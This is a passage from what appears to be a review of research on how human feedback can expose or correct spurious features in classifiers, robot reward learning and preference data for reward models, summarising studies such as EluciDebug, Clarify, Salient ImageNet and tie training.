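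If λ₁ is too large, the penalty outweighs the first term and the model's predictions are no better than chance. Developers usually choose such constants by testing several values on held-out data, but here that data may contain the same misleading pattern as the training data. Ross and colleagues recommend a value that makes the first two terms about equal in size, and found that an error of a factor of ten in this value made little difference.

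People could instead mark what the model should look at. *Impact of Feedback Type on Explanatory Interactive Learning* (Hagos, Curran and Mac Namee, 2022) compared this with marking what the model should ignore, using pictures of clothes with small squares added as decoys. Marking the decoys raised the overlap between the model's focus and the clothes from 0.27 to 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1, while marking the clothes raised it to 0.44. But the model without any feedback was the most accurate, at about 88 per cent, compared with 85 to 86 per cent for both kinds of feedback. The decoys had evidently not misled it much, so the experiment provides little evidence about repairing a model that is badly misled. Hagos and colleagues also used perfect marks and warn that real ones may be less accurate.

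The result seems to conflict with the grocery-robot study, in which ticking useful features worked better than crossing out useless ones. But people in that study had to go through 84 features before any training, whereas in explanatory interactive learning they only have to consider what the model already uses.

### Editing the words behind a prediction

Word lists are easier to correct than image regions because a person can read them. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) introduces EluciDebug, a program that looks like an e-mail client and sorts messages into two folders. For each message, it shows the words that affected the prediction, with larger letters for stronger evidence. A separate chart shows every word the classifier uses, with one bar for each folder. Users can add or remove words, or drag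 a bar to change how strongly a word indicates a folder.

The classifier, called naive Bayes, estimates how likely a word w is in a folder c:

Pr(w | c) = ( p_wc + F_wc ) / ( Σ p + Σ F )

F_wc is how often the word has occurred in messages labelled c, and p_wc is a number of imaginary extra occurrences, normally 1. The sums run over all words. Users change p_wc by dragging a bar. If "player" has occurred three times in each of two equally large folders, Hockey and Baseball, both counts are 3 + 1 = 4, and the word indicates neither sport. If a user then raises p for Hockey from 1 to 5, the Hockey count becomes 3 + 5 = 8, while the Baseball count stays at 4. Ignoring the small change in the totals, each "player" in a new message now doubles the odds of Hockey, so three multiply the odds by eight.

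Real occurrences would normally outweigh the imaginary ones as the user labelled more messages. Kulesza and colleagues prevented this by increasing p in step with the counts, because people stop giving feedback to a system that seems to ignore it. But this also keeps a mistaken edit from fading as labels accumulate. They knew that users' feedback can make predictions worse, and gave EluciDebug unlimited undo, but the user still has to notice the mistake.

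They tested the program on 77 people with little or no programming experience. The classifier started with five messages about hockey and five about baseball, and each person had 30 minutes to make it as accurate as possible. Forty people used the full program, and the other 37 used a version that had no explanations and only let them label messages.

| Average per person | Could see and edit words | Could only label messages |
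|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 47 | 182 |
| F1 score of the classifier they used | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| F1 score if the classifier used all words in the labelled messages | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Score on a test of how the classifier works (out of 24) | 15.8 | 10.4 |

People who could edit words built better classifiers than people who could only label messages, and each of their actions raised the F1 score by about twice as much. But the labellers' classifier could use only ten words at a time, chosen by information gain. When Kulesza and colleagues retrained the classifiers on all the words, the labellers' classifiers did better, because the labellers had labelled almost four times as many messages. When the two groups were compared after an equal number of actions, the labellers never did better than the editors. As in the earlier experiments on feature labels, editing features helps most when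 labelled examples are scarce.

The editors scored 52 per cent higher on the test of understanding. Most of the difference came from "subtle" words, which have no obvious connection with a topic but affect the prediction because they occur in the training messages. The editors scored 6.8 out of 8 on these and the others 2.8. A person has to notice such words to catch a spurious feature. The test somewhat favoured the editors, however, because they had a chart of the classifier's words in front of them, while the others had to work from three short messages. It shows that people can read such a chart, but not that they remember what the classifier relies on.

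On average, the editors removed 7.4 of the program's ten initial words. With only ten training messages, many of those words probably separated the sports by chance, so removing them was sensible. Kulesza and colleagues did not check whether the words people added were relevant. Their test messages came from the same newsgroups as the training messages, so a word like "writes" would still have helped. Seeing the classifier's words can also lead people to endorse chance patterns, as in Daee and colleagues' experiment with kitchen reviews.

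### Noticing the background without rejecting the model

Wrong features are harder to spot in pictures, because a highlighted region does not come with a name. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to imagine that they tested products for a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw pictures of dogs, the breed the classifier had predicted for each, and a map, made by one of three methods, of the pixels that had influenced the prediction. They rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), and gave a reason.

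| Median recommendation | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal classifier | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Classifier that relied on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Classifier trained on some wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

With each kind of map, most people who saw the classifier that relied on the background noticed the problem and said that the map did not highlight the part they expected. Yet their ratings varied widely, and some still recommended the classifier. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people did not reject it as convincingly as they did the other faulty classifiers.

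The medians support a slightly milder conclusion. The background lowered the median rating from 4 to 2 with two of the three maps and made no difference with the third, Integrated Gradients. With SmoothGrad, the median rating was no higher than for the classifier trained on wrong labels.

People mostly judged the classifiers by their predictions. They rejected a classifier trained on wrong labels because it named the wrong breeds, and they hardly used the maps. Predictions are much less useful for spotting a classifier that relies on the background, because it can name every breed correctly as long as each breed appears in its usual setting. To reject it, a person has to believe that the setting will change, and participants were not told whether the company's customers would photograph their dogs somewhere else.

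### Describing the errors in words

Lee, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Clarify*, got better results from 26 people recruited online, who had some programming experience but did not need to know anything about machine learning. Their program, also called Clarify, takes one class at a time and shows the pictures the model classified correctly beside those it got wrong, but does not show what the model relied on. The user then completes the sentence "The AI is often wrong on images that have ____ in it."

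One task was to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds in the training pictures appear over water, so a model that relies on the background will misclassify a duck in a forest. A user who compares the pictures on the left and right may see that those on the right are full of trees and write "forest".

Clarify then checks the description. It uses CLIP, a model that measures how well a phrase fits a picture, to divide the pictures into those that match the phrase and those that do not. It also calculates a score:

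error score = 2 × ( accuracy − 0.5 )

Here, accuracy measures how well the phrase separates the model's errors from its correct answers, with both groups weighted equally. If "forest" fits 80 per cent of the errors and 20 per cent of the correct answers, the accuracy is 0.8 and the score is 0.6. A phrase unrelated to the errors scores about 0. The user can try as many phrases as they like.

To retrain the model, Clarify splits that class's training pictures in the same way and minimises the larger of the two groups' average losses. This means the model can no longer make up for errors on waterbirds in forests by doing well on easy pictures of waterbirds at sea. The user never has to label individual pictures.

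Participants spent an average of 2.7 minutes on each of two tasks. The second was to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where blond men are rare. Lee and colleagues measured accuracy on the group with the worst results, such as waterbirds on land, because a high average can hide poor accuracy on a small group.

| Training method | Birds: worst group | Birds: average | Blond hair: worst group | Blond hair: average |
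|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.4% | 96.0% | 31.1% | 95.4% |
| Ordinary training with balanced classes | 48.6% | 95.2% | 65.8% | 93.4% |
| Retraining on non-experts' descriptions | 69.8% | 84.1% | 83.7% | 93.2% |
| Training with a group label for every picture | 81.3% | 88.1% | 89.2% | 91.8% |

The descriptions helped greatly with blond hair. Participants also found an error that the researchers had not known about, in which models missed people with very light or "dirty" blond hair. With birds, the gain for the worst group was modest and average accuracy fell by 12 points. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit because they use each person's best description, which Lee and colleagues picked by the retrained model's accuracy on the worst group. A user without group labels could not have picked it that way, although the error score would have been some guide.

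Many descriptions were poor. People wrote "forest" and "men", but also "beak", "wings", "teeth" and "been generated by ai". Lee and colleagues note that some descriptions were too general or only named the class. A useless phrase probably does less harm here than a wrong mark does under Ross and colleagues' penalty. Such a phrase divides the pictures into two groups that the model handles about equally well, so retraining on them should change little.

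### Why the two studies differ

Several differences between the tasks could explain why people seemed more capable in one study than in the other.

| | Adebayo and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What people saw | Pictures, predictions and maps of influential pixels | Correctly and wrongly classified pictures side by side |
| What they did | Decided whether to recommend the model | Described what the errors had in common |
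| Response to their answer | None | A score, and the chance to try again |
| Measure of success | The person's rating | The retrained model's accuracy |

The participants in the first study may have been just as able as Lee and colleagues' participants to say that the model relied on the background, and most did report that its focus was wrong. But they also had to decide how much this mattered, which depends on how the company's customers would use the model. Lee and colleagues did not ask anyone to judge that. Their participants compared errors with correct answers, which makes the feature easier to find, and the program tested each guess against the data.

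A further experiment, with the same model and pictures in both tasks, would be needed to tell which difference matters most. The two displays also suit different situations. Clarify needs pictures that the model gets wrong. If every waterbird in the collection were over water, there would be no errors to compare, but a map could still show that the model relies on the water.

Describing errors also works on a larger scale. Lee and colleagues used Clarify themselves on ImageNet and found 31 groups of pictures on which a standard model often failed, such as sliding doors on cars rather than in buildings. Retraining raised average accuracy on these groups from 21.1 to 28.7 per cent and lowered overall accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. The small improvement suggests that finding a wrong feature can be easier than removing it.

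### Does the order of explanations bias the feedback?

In a debugging session, people see dozens of explanations in a row, and the early ones might affect how they judge the rest. In 2021, Nourani and colleagues reported that people who saw a system do well at first later relied on it too much and made more mistakes themselves, while those who saw early errors underrated it. If the same happens in explanatory interactive learning, a model that starts well could lead people to approve bad explanations.

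Pesenti and colleagues doubted that the finding applied, because participants in that study chose which items to inspect and could not correct the system. They ran two experiments with 713 people in total. Participants saw blurred photographs, each with a box that supposedly showed where a classifier had found a face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it onto the face. The classifier was fictitious, so the researchers could decide when it appeared to make mistakes.

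In the first experiment, 359 people judged 40 photographs, and 60 per cent of the boxes were correct. For one group the share of correct boxes rose from 40 per cent in the first half to 80 per cent in the second, for another it fell from 80 to 40, and for a third it stayed at 60. All three groups did about equally well, with their own boxes covering 75 or 76 per cent of the face on average. Order had its clearest effect on difficult photographs with wrong boxes. There, the final boxes of people who had seen many errors early overlapped the wrong one by 19 per cent, compared with 24 per cent in the other two groups.

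The second experiment, with 354 people, had two sessions, and participants believed that the model had learned from their feedback between them. In the first session, 40, 60 or 80 per cent of the boxes were correct, depending on the group. The second session was identical for everyone. In the second session, all groups covered 78 per cent of the face on average, and their agreement with the model did not depend on what they had seen in the first. Trust ratings did not differ between the groups in either experiment.

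People in the first experiment were not drawn far towards the wrong explanations they were shown. Half of the wrong boxes overlapped the correct position by a quarter and the other half missed it completely, so a perfect participant's boxes would have overlapped the wrong ones by 12.5 per cent on average. Participants' actual boxes overlapped them by 18 per cent.

This is reassuring about order, but the task made irrelevant evidence easy to detect. Participants already knew what a face looks like and that a face detector should rely on it. They only had to locate the relevant feature, without judging whether a feature was relevant. That judgment can fail regardless of order. For example, a graphologist checking a model's explanations would probably approve of its reliance on large handwriting.

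### Object or background?

Researchers can also ask people a question simple enough to answer without a theory of the task. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) asked Mechanical Turk workers about the five internal features that mattered most when a network recognised each of 232 kinds of object, 1,160 features in all. For each feature, workers saw the five pictures that activated it most, heatmaps of the regions responsible, and versions of the pictures that exaggerated the feature. A second panel gave a definition and sample pictures of the kind of object.

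The workers were asked whether the highlighted part belonged to the main object, to separate objects or to the background, not whether the feature was spurious. Five workers judged each feature. If most of them chose "main object", Singla and Feizi called the feature core; otherwise they called it spurious. They labelled 160 features, or about 14 per cent, as spurious, and these occurred in 93 of the 232 classes. One example is fingers, which often appear in pictures of sticking plasters.

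The judgements carried over well to new pictures. Singla and Feizi had workers check a sample of the 65 pictures in each class that most activated a feature. In 95 per cent of cases, the feature still picked out the same thing. Researchers could therefore use a few judgements to label tens of thousands of pictures.

The researchers then used these labels to test whether models rely on the spurious regions, by adding noise to one region at a time. For pictures of drakes, noise in any of the spurious regions lowered a standard model's accuracy by more than 40 percentage points, while noise in the core regions lowered it by less than 5.

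Singla and Feizi acknowledge that the method may miss features that have no specific location in the picture, such as a person's gender or race. Heatmaps for "male" and "smiling" would both cover the face. An object's colour poses the same problem. Lee and colleagues found features in ImageNet that included black minivans, red mushrooms and pink velvet. A heatmap for "black" on a black minivan would highlight the minivan, and a worker would correctly answer that this is the main object. The feature would then count as core, even though a minivan need not be black.

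The question also defines anything outside the object as spurious. This suits a task like naming the object, but not one where the surroundings matter. For example, a model trained to find dangerous places to swim should use the waves around the swimmer.

### Judging altered pictures

Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* that a map can also fail to show that a model relies on an object's size or colour, and cannot highlight something that is absent. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.) Their method shows people a changed picture instead of a map.

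A program alters a picture until the classifier changes its answer. A teacher then compares the two pictures and decides whether the feature that matters has changed. Suppose the classifier is meant to recognise blond hair but partly relies on the person's sex. The program may change the answer from "blond" to "not blond" by turning a blond woman into a blond man. The teacher sees that the hair is still blond, so the new picture is added to the training data with the label "blond". This gives the model a kind of example that the original data lacked. The teacher needs to know what blond hair looks like, but doesn't have to name the spurious feature or even suspect there is one.

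The method can also reveal features that a heatmap would not. In one test, a model had to distinguish two stages of ovarian follicles, the small sacs in which egg cells develop. The correct sign is the arrangement of the cells around the egg, but follicles in the later stage are usually larger. A heatmap would highlight the follicle whether the model relied on cell arrangement or size. In the altered pictures, the follicles grew or shrank, so the researchers could see that the model was relying on size.

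Bender and colleagues compared four teachers on a simple task: judging the brightness of a small square when it was correlated with the brightness of the background. The first teacher, called the "oracle", was a second model that had learned from data without this correlation. The second was a human who looked at pairs of pictures and accepted or rejected the change in each pair. The third automatically checked whether the change fell inside the region that mattered, and the fourth answered at random. After one round of retraining, the first three teachers had improved the model, the oracle most of all, while the random teacher had reduced it to guessing.

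The random teacher's failure shows that the improvement came from the teacher's judgement and not just from having more pictures, and that bad feedback can ruin a model that previously worked reasonably well. But random answers are wrong half the time, and the comparison did not include teachers who make occasional mistakes or consistently make the same one. It is also very easy to see whether a square has become brighter, so the human teacher's success is weak evidence about harder tasks, such as judging follicles.

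Most of the method's other results come from the oracle. With 1,000 training pictures and a strong spurious correlation, the method raised accuracy on the squares from 51.1 to 94.5 per cent, averaged over pictures with and without the spurious feature in each class. On the follicles, accuracy rose from 65.9 to 83.9 per cent. Bender and colleagues compared seven approaches, and theirs did best on four of five datasets, even though the competing methods that needed to know which pictures contained the spurious feature had that information. The results also depend on the program that alters the pictures, and with one alternative program, accuracy on the squares did not improve.

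A teacher's mistakes can harm the model in this method because the teacher's verdicts both supply new training labels and determine when to stop. Ordinary test data may contain the same spurious correlation as the training data, so Bender and colleagues choose the version of the model whose altered pictures the teacher accepts most often. If a teacher believes that size defines the stage of a follicle, they will accept pictures in which only the size has changed, and the procedure will select a model that relies on size.

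## Does teaching one feature at a time reduce the error?

Explanations and altered pictures can expose a wrong feature only after a model has learned it. Robotics researchers have tried to prevent the error by tying each piece of feedback to a single feature. A demonstration or correction usually changes several features at once, so the learner must work out which one the person meant. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a person showing a robot how to keep a cup away from a laptop. If the person also happens to keep the cup upright and move it in a curve, a single demonstration fits all three goals.

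### One feature per correction

Suppose a robot arm carries a cup of coffee too high above a table. Someone pushes the arm down, which also moves it closer to a laptop. Most robots that work near people give way to a push and then return to their planned path. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) instead treat the push as evidence of what the person wants.

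Their robot scores a path by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the results, and it follows the path with the highest score. A push affects only one moment, so the robot first estimates the whole path that the person would prefer, by bending the planned path smoothly towards the push. It then compares the two paths and updates the weight of each feature i:

new weight_i = old weight_i + α × ( Φ_i(corrected path) − Φ_i(planned path) )

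Here Φ_i is the total of feature i along a path, and α is the step size. Any feature with a higher total on the corrected path gains weight, whether or not the person cared about it.

In 2018 Bajcsy and colleagues proposed updating only the weight of the feature that the push changed most. Losey and colleagues call this rule "one-at-a-time" and the original rule "all-at-once". The table shows what each rule would learn from two pushes by a person who only wants the cup lower, if both weights start at 0 and α is 1.

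| | Careful push | Clumsy push |
|---|---|---|
| Change in closeness to the table | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Change in closeness to the laptop | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| All-at-once: weights of table and laptop | 0.4 and 0.2 | 0.4 and 0.5 |
| One-at-a-time: weights of table and laptop | 0.4 and 0 | 0 and 0.5 |

After the careful push, the all-at-once robot lowers the cup but also tends to move towards the laptop. If someone put the laptop at the far end of the table, the arm would swing out towards it. The one-at-a-time robot avoids this mistake, but after the clumsy push it learns only the wrong feature.

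The one-at-a-time rule simplifies a better one. Losey and colleagues first ask how the features would change if the robot gave more weight to feature i and planned a new path. A person who wants more of feature i should change the features in roughly the same way. If a lower path always passes closer to the laptop, this calculation would account for that. But it takes too long while the arm is moving, so the researchers assume that changing a weight mainly changes its own feature. That assumption is least accurate when two features are closely linked, which is also when the robot most needs help telling them apart.

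In a simulation, a simulated person wanted the coffee carried lower but also tended to pull it towards their own body. They had to correct the all-at-once robot during 5.24 timesteps on average and the one-at-a-time robot during 3.56. When the simulated person made perfect corrections, the two robots behaved identically.

The results with real people were mixed. Twelve people, all but one with a technical background, corrected a robot arm that was carrying a cup. In one task the arm carried the cup too high, and in the other it also held the cup at the wrong angle. When both features were wrong, the robot that learned one feature at a time finished with weights significantly closer to the right ones. When only the height was wrong, it was better at leaving the angle alone but worse at learning the height. Losey and colleagues call this surprising and do not explain it. Some pushes may have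 tilted the cup more than they lowered it, in which case the robot would have ignored the lowering.

The one-at-a-time robot also changed its weights in the wrong direction less often in both tasks. Part of this improvement is automatic, because a robot that changes one weight per correction makes fewer changes of any kind. Participants reported having to undo fewer mistakes, but they knew which rule the robot was using. The force they applied and the time they spent on corrections did not differ significantly.

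The method requires a person who knows what is wrong and can push the robot in a way that changes that feature more than any other. According to *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025), Learning from Corrections studies also assume that people correct a robot only when it departs significantly from the goal, and that they can accurately predict whether a correction is necessary. If someone corrects a path that was already good, the method still picks a feature and changes its weight.

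Losey and colleagues also treat each correction as independent, although a person may lower the cup first and straighten it a second later. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) points out that people cannot fix everything at once. Someone correcting a robot that carries a bag may get its distance from an obstacle right in one stretch and its grip on the bag right in another, but never both throughout. A robot that considers several corrections together could recognise that the person wanted both.

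### When the robot lacks the right feature

If the person pushes the arm away from the laptop but the robot has features only for height and cup angle, either update rule would credit the push to one of those. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) explain in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* that tracking uncertainty does not solve this problem, because the robot estimates which of its hypotheses is correct without checking whether any of them is.

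Later work adds a number, β, for how well the known features explain what the person did:

P(corrected path) ∝ e^(β × reward of that path)

If some set of weights makes the corrected path look good, a high β fits the correction. If no set of weights makes it look better than other paths, a β near zero fits best. When β falls below a threshold, the robot stops updating its weights and asks the person to teach it a new feature.

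This test catches only corrections that the known features cannot explain. If the push away from the laptop also lifted the cup, a preference for a higher cup would explain the push well, so β would stay high. The robot would then learn the wrong feature without asking for help.

The person may not notice a missing feature either. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, simulated teachers who showed a learner how to sort objects into bins. Some learners lacked a feature they needed, so no number of examples could have taught them the task. Without feedback from the learner, the simulated teachers significantly overestimated how well it was doing. They judged its progress much more accurately when it indicated which bin it expected before each example. A teacher program that allowed for missing features could work out which one the learner lacked.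 The teacher could tell from the feedback when more examples would be useless, but the feedback did not enable a learner with a missing feature to do the task.

### Feature traces

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021), a robot that has detected a missing feature asks the person for a "feature trace" instead of more demonstrations, which would again change many features at once. The person moves the robot from a state where the feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach "close to the laptop", for example, the person starts with the arm above the laptop and moves it away until the distance feels safe.

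A neural network φ then learns to give each state a value between 0 and 1. The Bradley–Terry model, with φ in place of the reward, gives the probability that the feature is stronger in one state than in another. Training minimises

L = −Σ log σ( φ(s) − φ(s′) ) − ½ Σ log [ σ( φ(a) − φ(b) ) × σ( φ(b) − φ(a) ) ]

The first sum runs over all pairs of states in the same trace, with s before s′, and shrinks as the value falls along the trace. In the second sum, a and b are either the starting points or the end points of two different traces. This sum is smallest when φ(a) and φ(b) are equal, so all traces start at about the same value and end at about the same value.

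The person never has to give the feature a numerical value, and a few traces supply many comparisons. A trace of 39 states, the average length in the experiments, contains 741 pairs. Ten such traces give 7,410 pairs, plus 90 from comparing their starting and end points.

Traces can still be confounded. If every trace moves the arm from the laptop towards a window, the network may learn "far from the window" instead. Bobu and colleagues therefore recommend traces that leave the laptop in all directions and start at different heights. They still found it "surprisingly difficult" to train the network on both the arm's positions and its orientation, because the two were spuriously correlated. They gave it only one or the other, which requires somebody to know beforehand which one the feature depends on.

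With traces from an expert who knew how the algorithm worked, the networks learned most of six features well. They learned only the rough shape of the hardest feature, which discouraged the arm from hitting two objects or passing between them. In all three tasks, the rewards that used traces were closer to the true reward than those learned by a standard method from demonstrations, although the demonstrations contained more recorded states.

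Twelve other people then taught three features (distance from the table, from the laptop and from a person) in a simulator, using ten traces for each. Their features had significantly lower error than networks with random values. The difference between their features and the experts' was not significant (p = 0.096), but twelve people are too few to show that the two were equally good. Bobu and colleagues expected some loss of quality.

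When combined with features the robot already had and an expert's corrections, the features these people taught produced better rewards on the real arm than an expert's demonstrations did. In the 2022 study, people taught every feature from scratch. Traces still usually did better than demonstrations, but the results were less clear when novices had taught the features in simulation.

All twelve participants had technical backgrounds, so they were non-experts only in this method. More importantly, the researchers told them which features to teach. The study therefore shows that people can teach a feature they have been given, but not that they would choose the right one. Someone who wrongly believed that the cup's distance from the window mattered could provide excellent traces for it, and the network would accurately learn an irrelevant feature. Some relevant features are also hard to demonstrate.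 Bobu and colleagues mention comfort, which a person may care about without knowing how to move a robot arm from a more comfortable position to a less comfortable one.

*Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* leaves the person out of this step. A language model proposes features that might explain the demonstrations, and a standard algorithm then assigns weights to them. The system can add missing features without human help and learns from few demonstrations. However, it relies on the language model to predict what usually matters, which may not match what this person wants.

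### Questions from the learner

People may find it easier to answer a question about a feature than to think of the feature themselves. In 2012 Cakmak and Thomaz described three kinds of question that a robot can ask while it learns a movement. It can ask for a demonstration, for a label ("Is this right?") or about a feature ("Does it matter whether the cup is upright?"). The answer to a feature question could settle directly whether the feature matters, which might still be unclear after many demonstrations.

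Cakmak and Thomaz did not give the robot a way to choose among the three, but Bullard, Thomaz and Chernova did in *Towards Intelligent Arbitration of Diverse Active Learning Queries*. Their robot had to learn to recognise main dishes, snacks, fruit and drinks using 90 features, much like those in the grocery study. It could ask once which features were useful, and from then on it ignored all the others.

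One group of strategies followed a fixed order and asked about features first. Another strategy worked out which question would most improve

U = w₁ × (average separation) + w₂ × (class balance)

Separation is the gap between the highest and lowest probabilities that a classifier assigns to the objects in view. Balance is the number of examples in the smallest class divided by the number in the largest. The terms w₁ and w₂ are weights. If no question would raise U, the robot does not ask one.

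On the easier task, packing a lunchbox, the robot's accuracy levelled off after about 20 questions when it asked about features first. When it asked only for demonstrations or only for labels, its accuracy took about 40 questions to level off and was still lower. When it chose its questions at random, its accuracy jumped once it happened to ask about features. The strategy based on U was clearly best only on the other task, preparing lunch, when the scene changed slowly. With that strategy, the robot waited for something new to appear, while with the others it used its questions on objects it had already seen.

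These results provide little evidence about the effect of wrong answers, because one of the researchers played the teacher. An error would probably do lasting damage, because the robot asks about features only once and, as in Frogger, cannot recover a feature that has been removed from its input.

The formula for U would not help detect the problem either, because a classifier can score well by being confident, even if it is wrong. Suppose every drink in the examples was on the left, and the classifier learned to rely on position. It might give a can on the left a 0.95 probability of being a drink and an apple on the right 0.05. The separation would be 0.90, so there would be little reason to ask another question.

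### Naming what separates two examples

A question about one pair of examples is narrower than a question about the whole task. In discriminative feature feedback, which Dasgupta and colleagues introduced in 2018, a person names a feature that separates two examples with different labels. Suppose a program confuses a complaint with a thank-you note, and both mention a refund. The person might say that only the complaint contains "still waiting". "Refund" cannot be the answer, because both messages contain it.

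Sivan Sabato says the method needs considerably fewer examples and considerably less computation than learning from labels alone. The theory provides a mistake bound, a limit on the total number of wrong predictions the learner can make. In the adversarial setting, this limit holds even when the examples arrive in the least helpful order.

The original guarantee assumes that the person's answers follow the rules of the method. Robust versions allow exceptions but have a higher limit. In earlier robust algorithms, the limit grew with the square of the number of exceptions. Sabato reduced this to growth in direct proportion, so doubling the number of exceptions doubles the part of the limit that depends on them, instead of quadrupling it.

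This helps with occasional slips, such as a misread message. It helps less with a mistaken belief, which adds an exception each time it leads the person to name a feature that does not fit. The number of exceptions grows with the number of examples, so the limit keeps rising.

A spurious feature might also cause no exceptions. If every complaint in the collection is longer than every thank-you note, a person can truthfully say that length separates each pair. The program can then rely on length and stay well within its limit, just as a classifier could rely on "writes" within the same newsgroups.

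### Working out why someone interrupted

People often notice that something is wrong before they can say what. *Learning Interpretable Features from Interventions* (Hedlund-Botti, Schalkwyk and colleagues, 2025) presents LIFI, a system in which the user only has to intervene. The robot then infers a feature that explains the failure, such as which way it is pointing a knife, and uses that feature to correct its behaviour.

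In *Towards Learning Interpretable Features from Interventions*, Hedlund-Botti, Moorman and colleagues (2024) design a first study in which people watch a robot do household chores, stop it when it does something wrong, pick the feature at fault and demonstrate the correct behaviour. A neural network learns to predict that feature from how the robot and the objects moved and when the person interrupted. A second network, which controls the robot, receives the predicted feature as an extra input.

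The 2025 study compared LIFI with a version that used no features, in an experiment with 48 people. The robot performed better with the features, and people trusted it more and found it easier and less work to use. This is the most direct evidence for inferring a feature from an intervention, but an overall improvement does not show how often the robot inferred the right feature.

A comparison in the 2024 plan would help settle this. It included a robot that inferred a feature and then deliberately used a different one. If people liked that robot just as much, the benefit would come from its apparent responsiveness, not from the feature.

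LIFI requires less effort from the user than the other methods, but it relies on stronger assumptions about people in general. Its network predicts the same feature for everyone who interrupts in the same situation. Two people might stop the robot at the same moment, one because the knife points at her and the other because it is moving too fast, and at least one would get the wrong correction.

A pilot study with 13 young adults also suggests that interruptions are a rough signal. Many participants did not stop the robot until it had failed beyond repair, for instance by sweeping all the "broken glass" onto the floor. By then the robot's position may be little help in identifying what it did wrong earlier. Participants also disagreed about what counted as a failure. Some did not mind when the robot bumped into things while putting away a bottle of bleach. Hedlund-Botti and colleagues planned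 to add a warning button for people to press before a mistake happened, and to tell participants that the robot should avoid collisions.

In the 2024 design, the robot also states its inference, for example "I think you interrupted because of X", so the user can reject a wrong feature before the robot acts on it. But a user with no clear reason in mind may accept any plausible suggestion, which would be another case of double use of data.

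## Can spurious features be kept out of preference data or removed from it?

A person who pushes a robot's arm can correct one feature at a time, but developers of language models train on hundreds of thousands of preference labels or more, most of which don't include the rater's reason. They can give raters better ways to judge answers, add pairs of answers that weaken the correlation between a spurious feature and raters' preferences, or correct the reward model afterwards.

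### What annotators have in front of them

A rater who cannot tell which of two answers is right has to go by something else, such as which one looks more thorough. Raters who can check the answers should therefore rely less on irrelevant features. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, compared three ways of annotating preference pairs. For each, they measured how much the new pairs raised the same starting reward model's average score on a set of benchmarks.

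| What the annotators had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| (Starting model) | 71.0 | |
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| The same, with preference attributes | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| The full protocol, with search engines and other tools | 74.2 | +3.2 |

For each pair, a language model wrote the preference attributes, which listed the type of task, how objective and controversial the choice was, the qualities a user would want, and a guideline for judging it. Under the full protocol, annotators also had to look up factual claims with a search engine and have a language model run any code. They could consult other language models but had to make the final decision themselves.

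The gain of 3.2 points is encouraging, but the full protocol added several things at once, so the comparison cannot show whether the search engine, the code checks or the written rules helped most. The annotators also labelled a different set of pairs under each condition. Liu and colleagues found the three sets about equally useful for training, with differences of up to 0.6 points. The gain of 0.4 points from the plainest condition is smaller than that, and the further 0.7 from the attributes is barely larger.

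More importantly, the benchmarks measure overall quality rather than the influence of spurious features. The score could have risen because annotators caught more factual errors, even if padding swayed them as much as before. The attributes could even encourage a preference for length if the language model lists "detailed" among the desired qualities and annotators mistake length for detail.

The finished reward models are less affected by style than earlier ones. On a benchmark that varies the style of the better and the worse answer, the main model with 8 billion parameters scored 97.0 per cent in the easiest condition and 86.5 in the hardest. An older model with 70 billion parameters fell from 92.1 to 54.0. But the new models learned from 26 million pairs, most of which language models and other reward models had filtered, so the annotators' tools can explain only part of the improvement.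 Adding data alone did little, since a version with 12 million unfiltered pairs added to the starting data did not improve on the starting model.

### How a tie changes the weights

Better tools for raters do not help with confounded feedback, but developers can address it by adding ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ in the irrelevant feature, such as length. Half of the ties are labeled as wins for the longer answer and half as wins for the shorter one. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) call this tie training in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*.

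Take the earlier example of 100 pairs in which the correct answer is longer in 90 and shorter in 10. When raters happened to pick the correct answer in only six of those ten, the Bradley–Terry model gave length a weight of 0.49. Fitting the same model again with ties gives:

| Ties added to the 100 pairs | Weight of correctness | Weight of length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| 20 | 1.03 | 0.30 |
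| 100 | 1.18 | 0.11 |

With a weight of 0.49 on length, the model gives the longer answer a 62 per cent chance of winning a tie. A label favouring the longer answer raises the weight in proportion to the remaining 38 per cent, while one favouring the shorter answer lowers it in proportion to the 62 per cent, so together they reduce the weight. At a weight of zero the two changes cancel, so the ties never push the weight below zero. The weight on correctness rises, because correctness now has to account for choices that the model had partly attributed to length.

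The calculation is the same whether length got its weight by chance or because it swayed the raters. Ties can therefore counteract judgements swayed by length as well as confounded feedback, provided the two responses in each pair really are equally good.

### Does more data make ties unnecessary?

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues argue that it does not. They study direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model, and assume that the model scores answers by adding up weighted features. They trace the weight of a spurious feature to two properties of the data: winning answers have more of the feature on average, and the feature correlates with a relevant one, so some of the relevant feature's weight "leaks" to it.

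For two features whose differences are always 1 or −1, as in the example, their equations reduce to

weight of length ≈ 2 × ( m_length − ρ × m_correct ) / ( 1 − ρ² )

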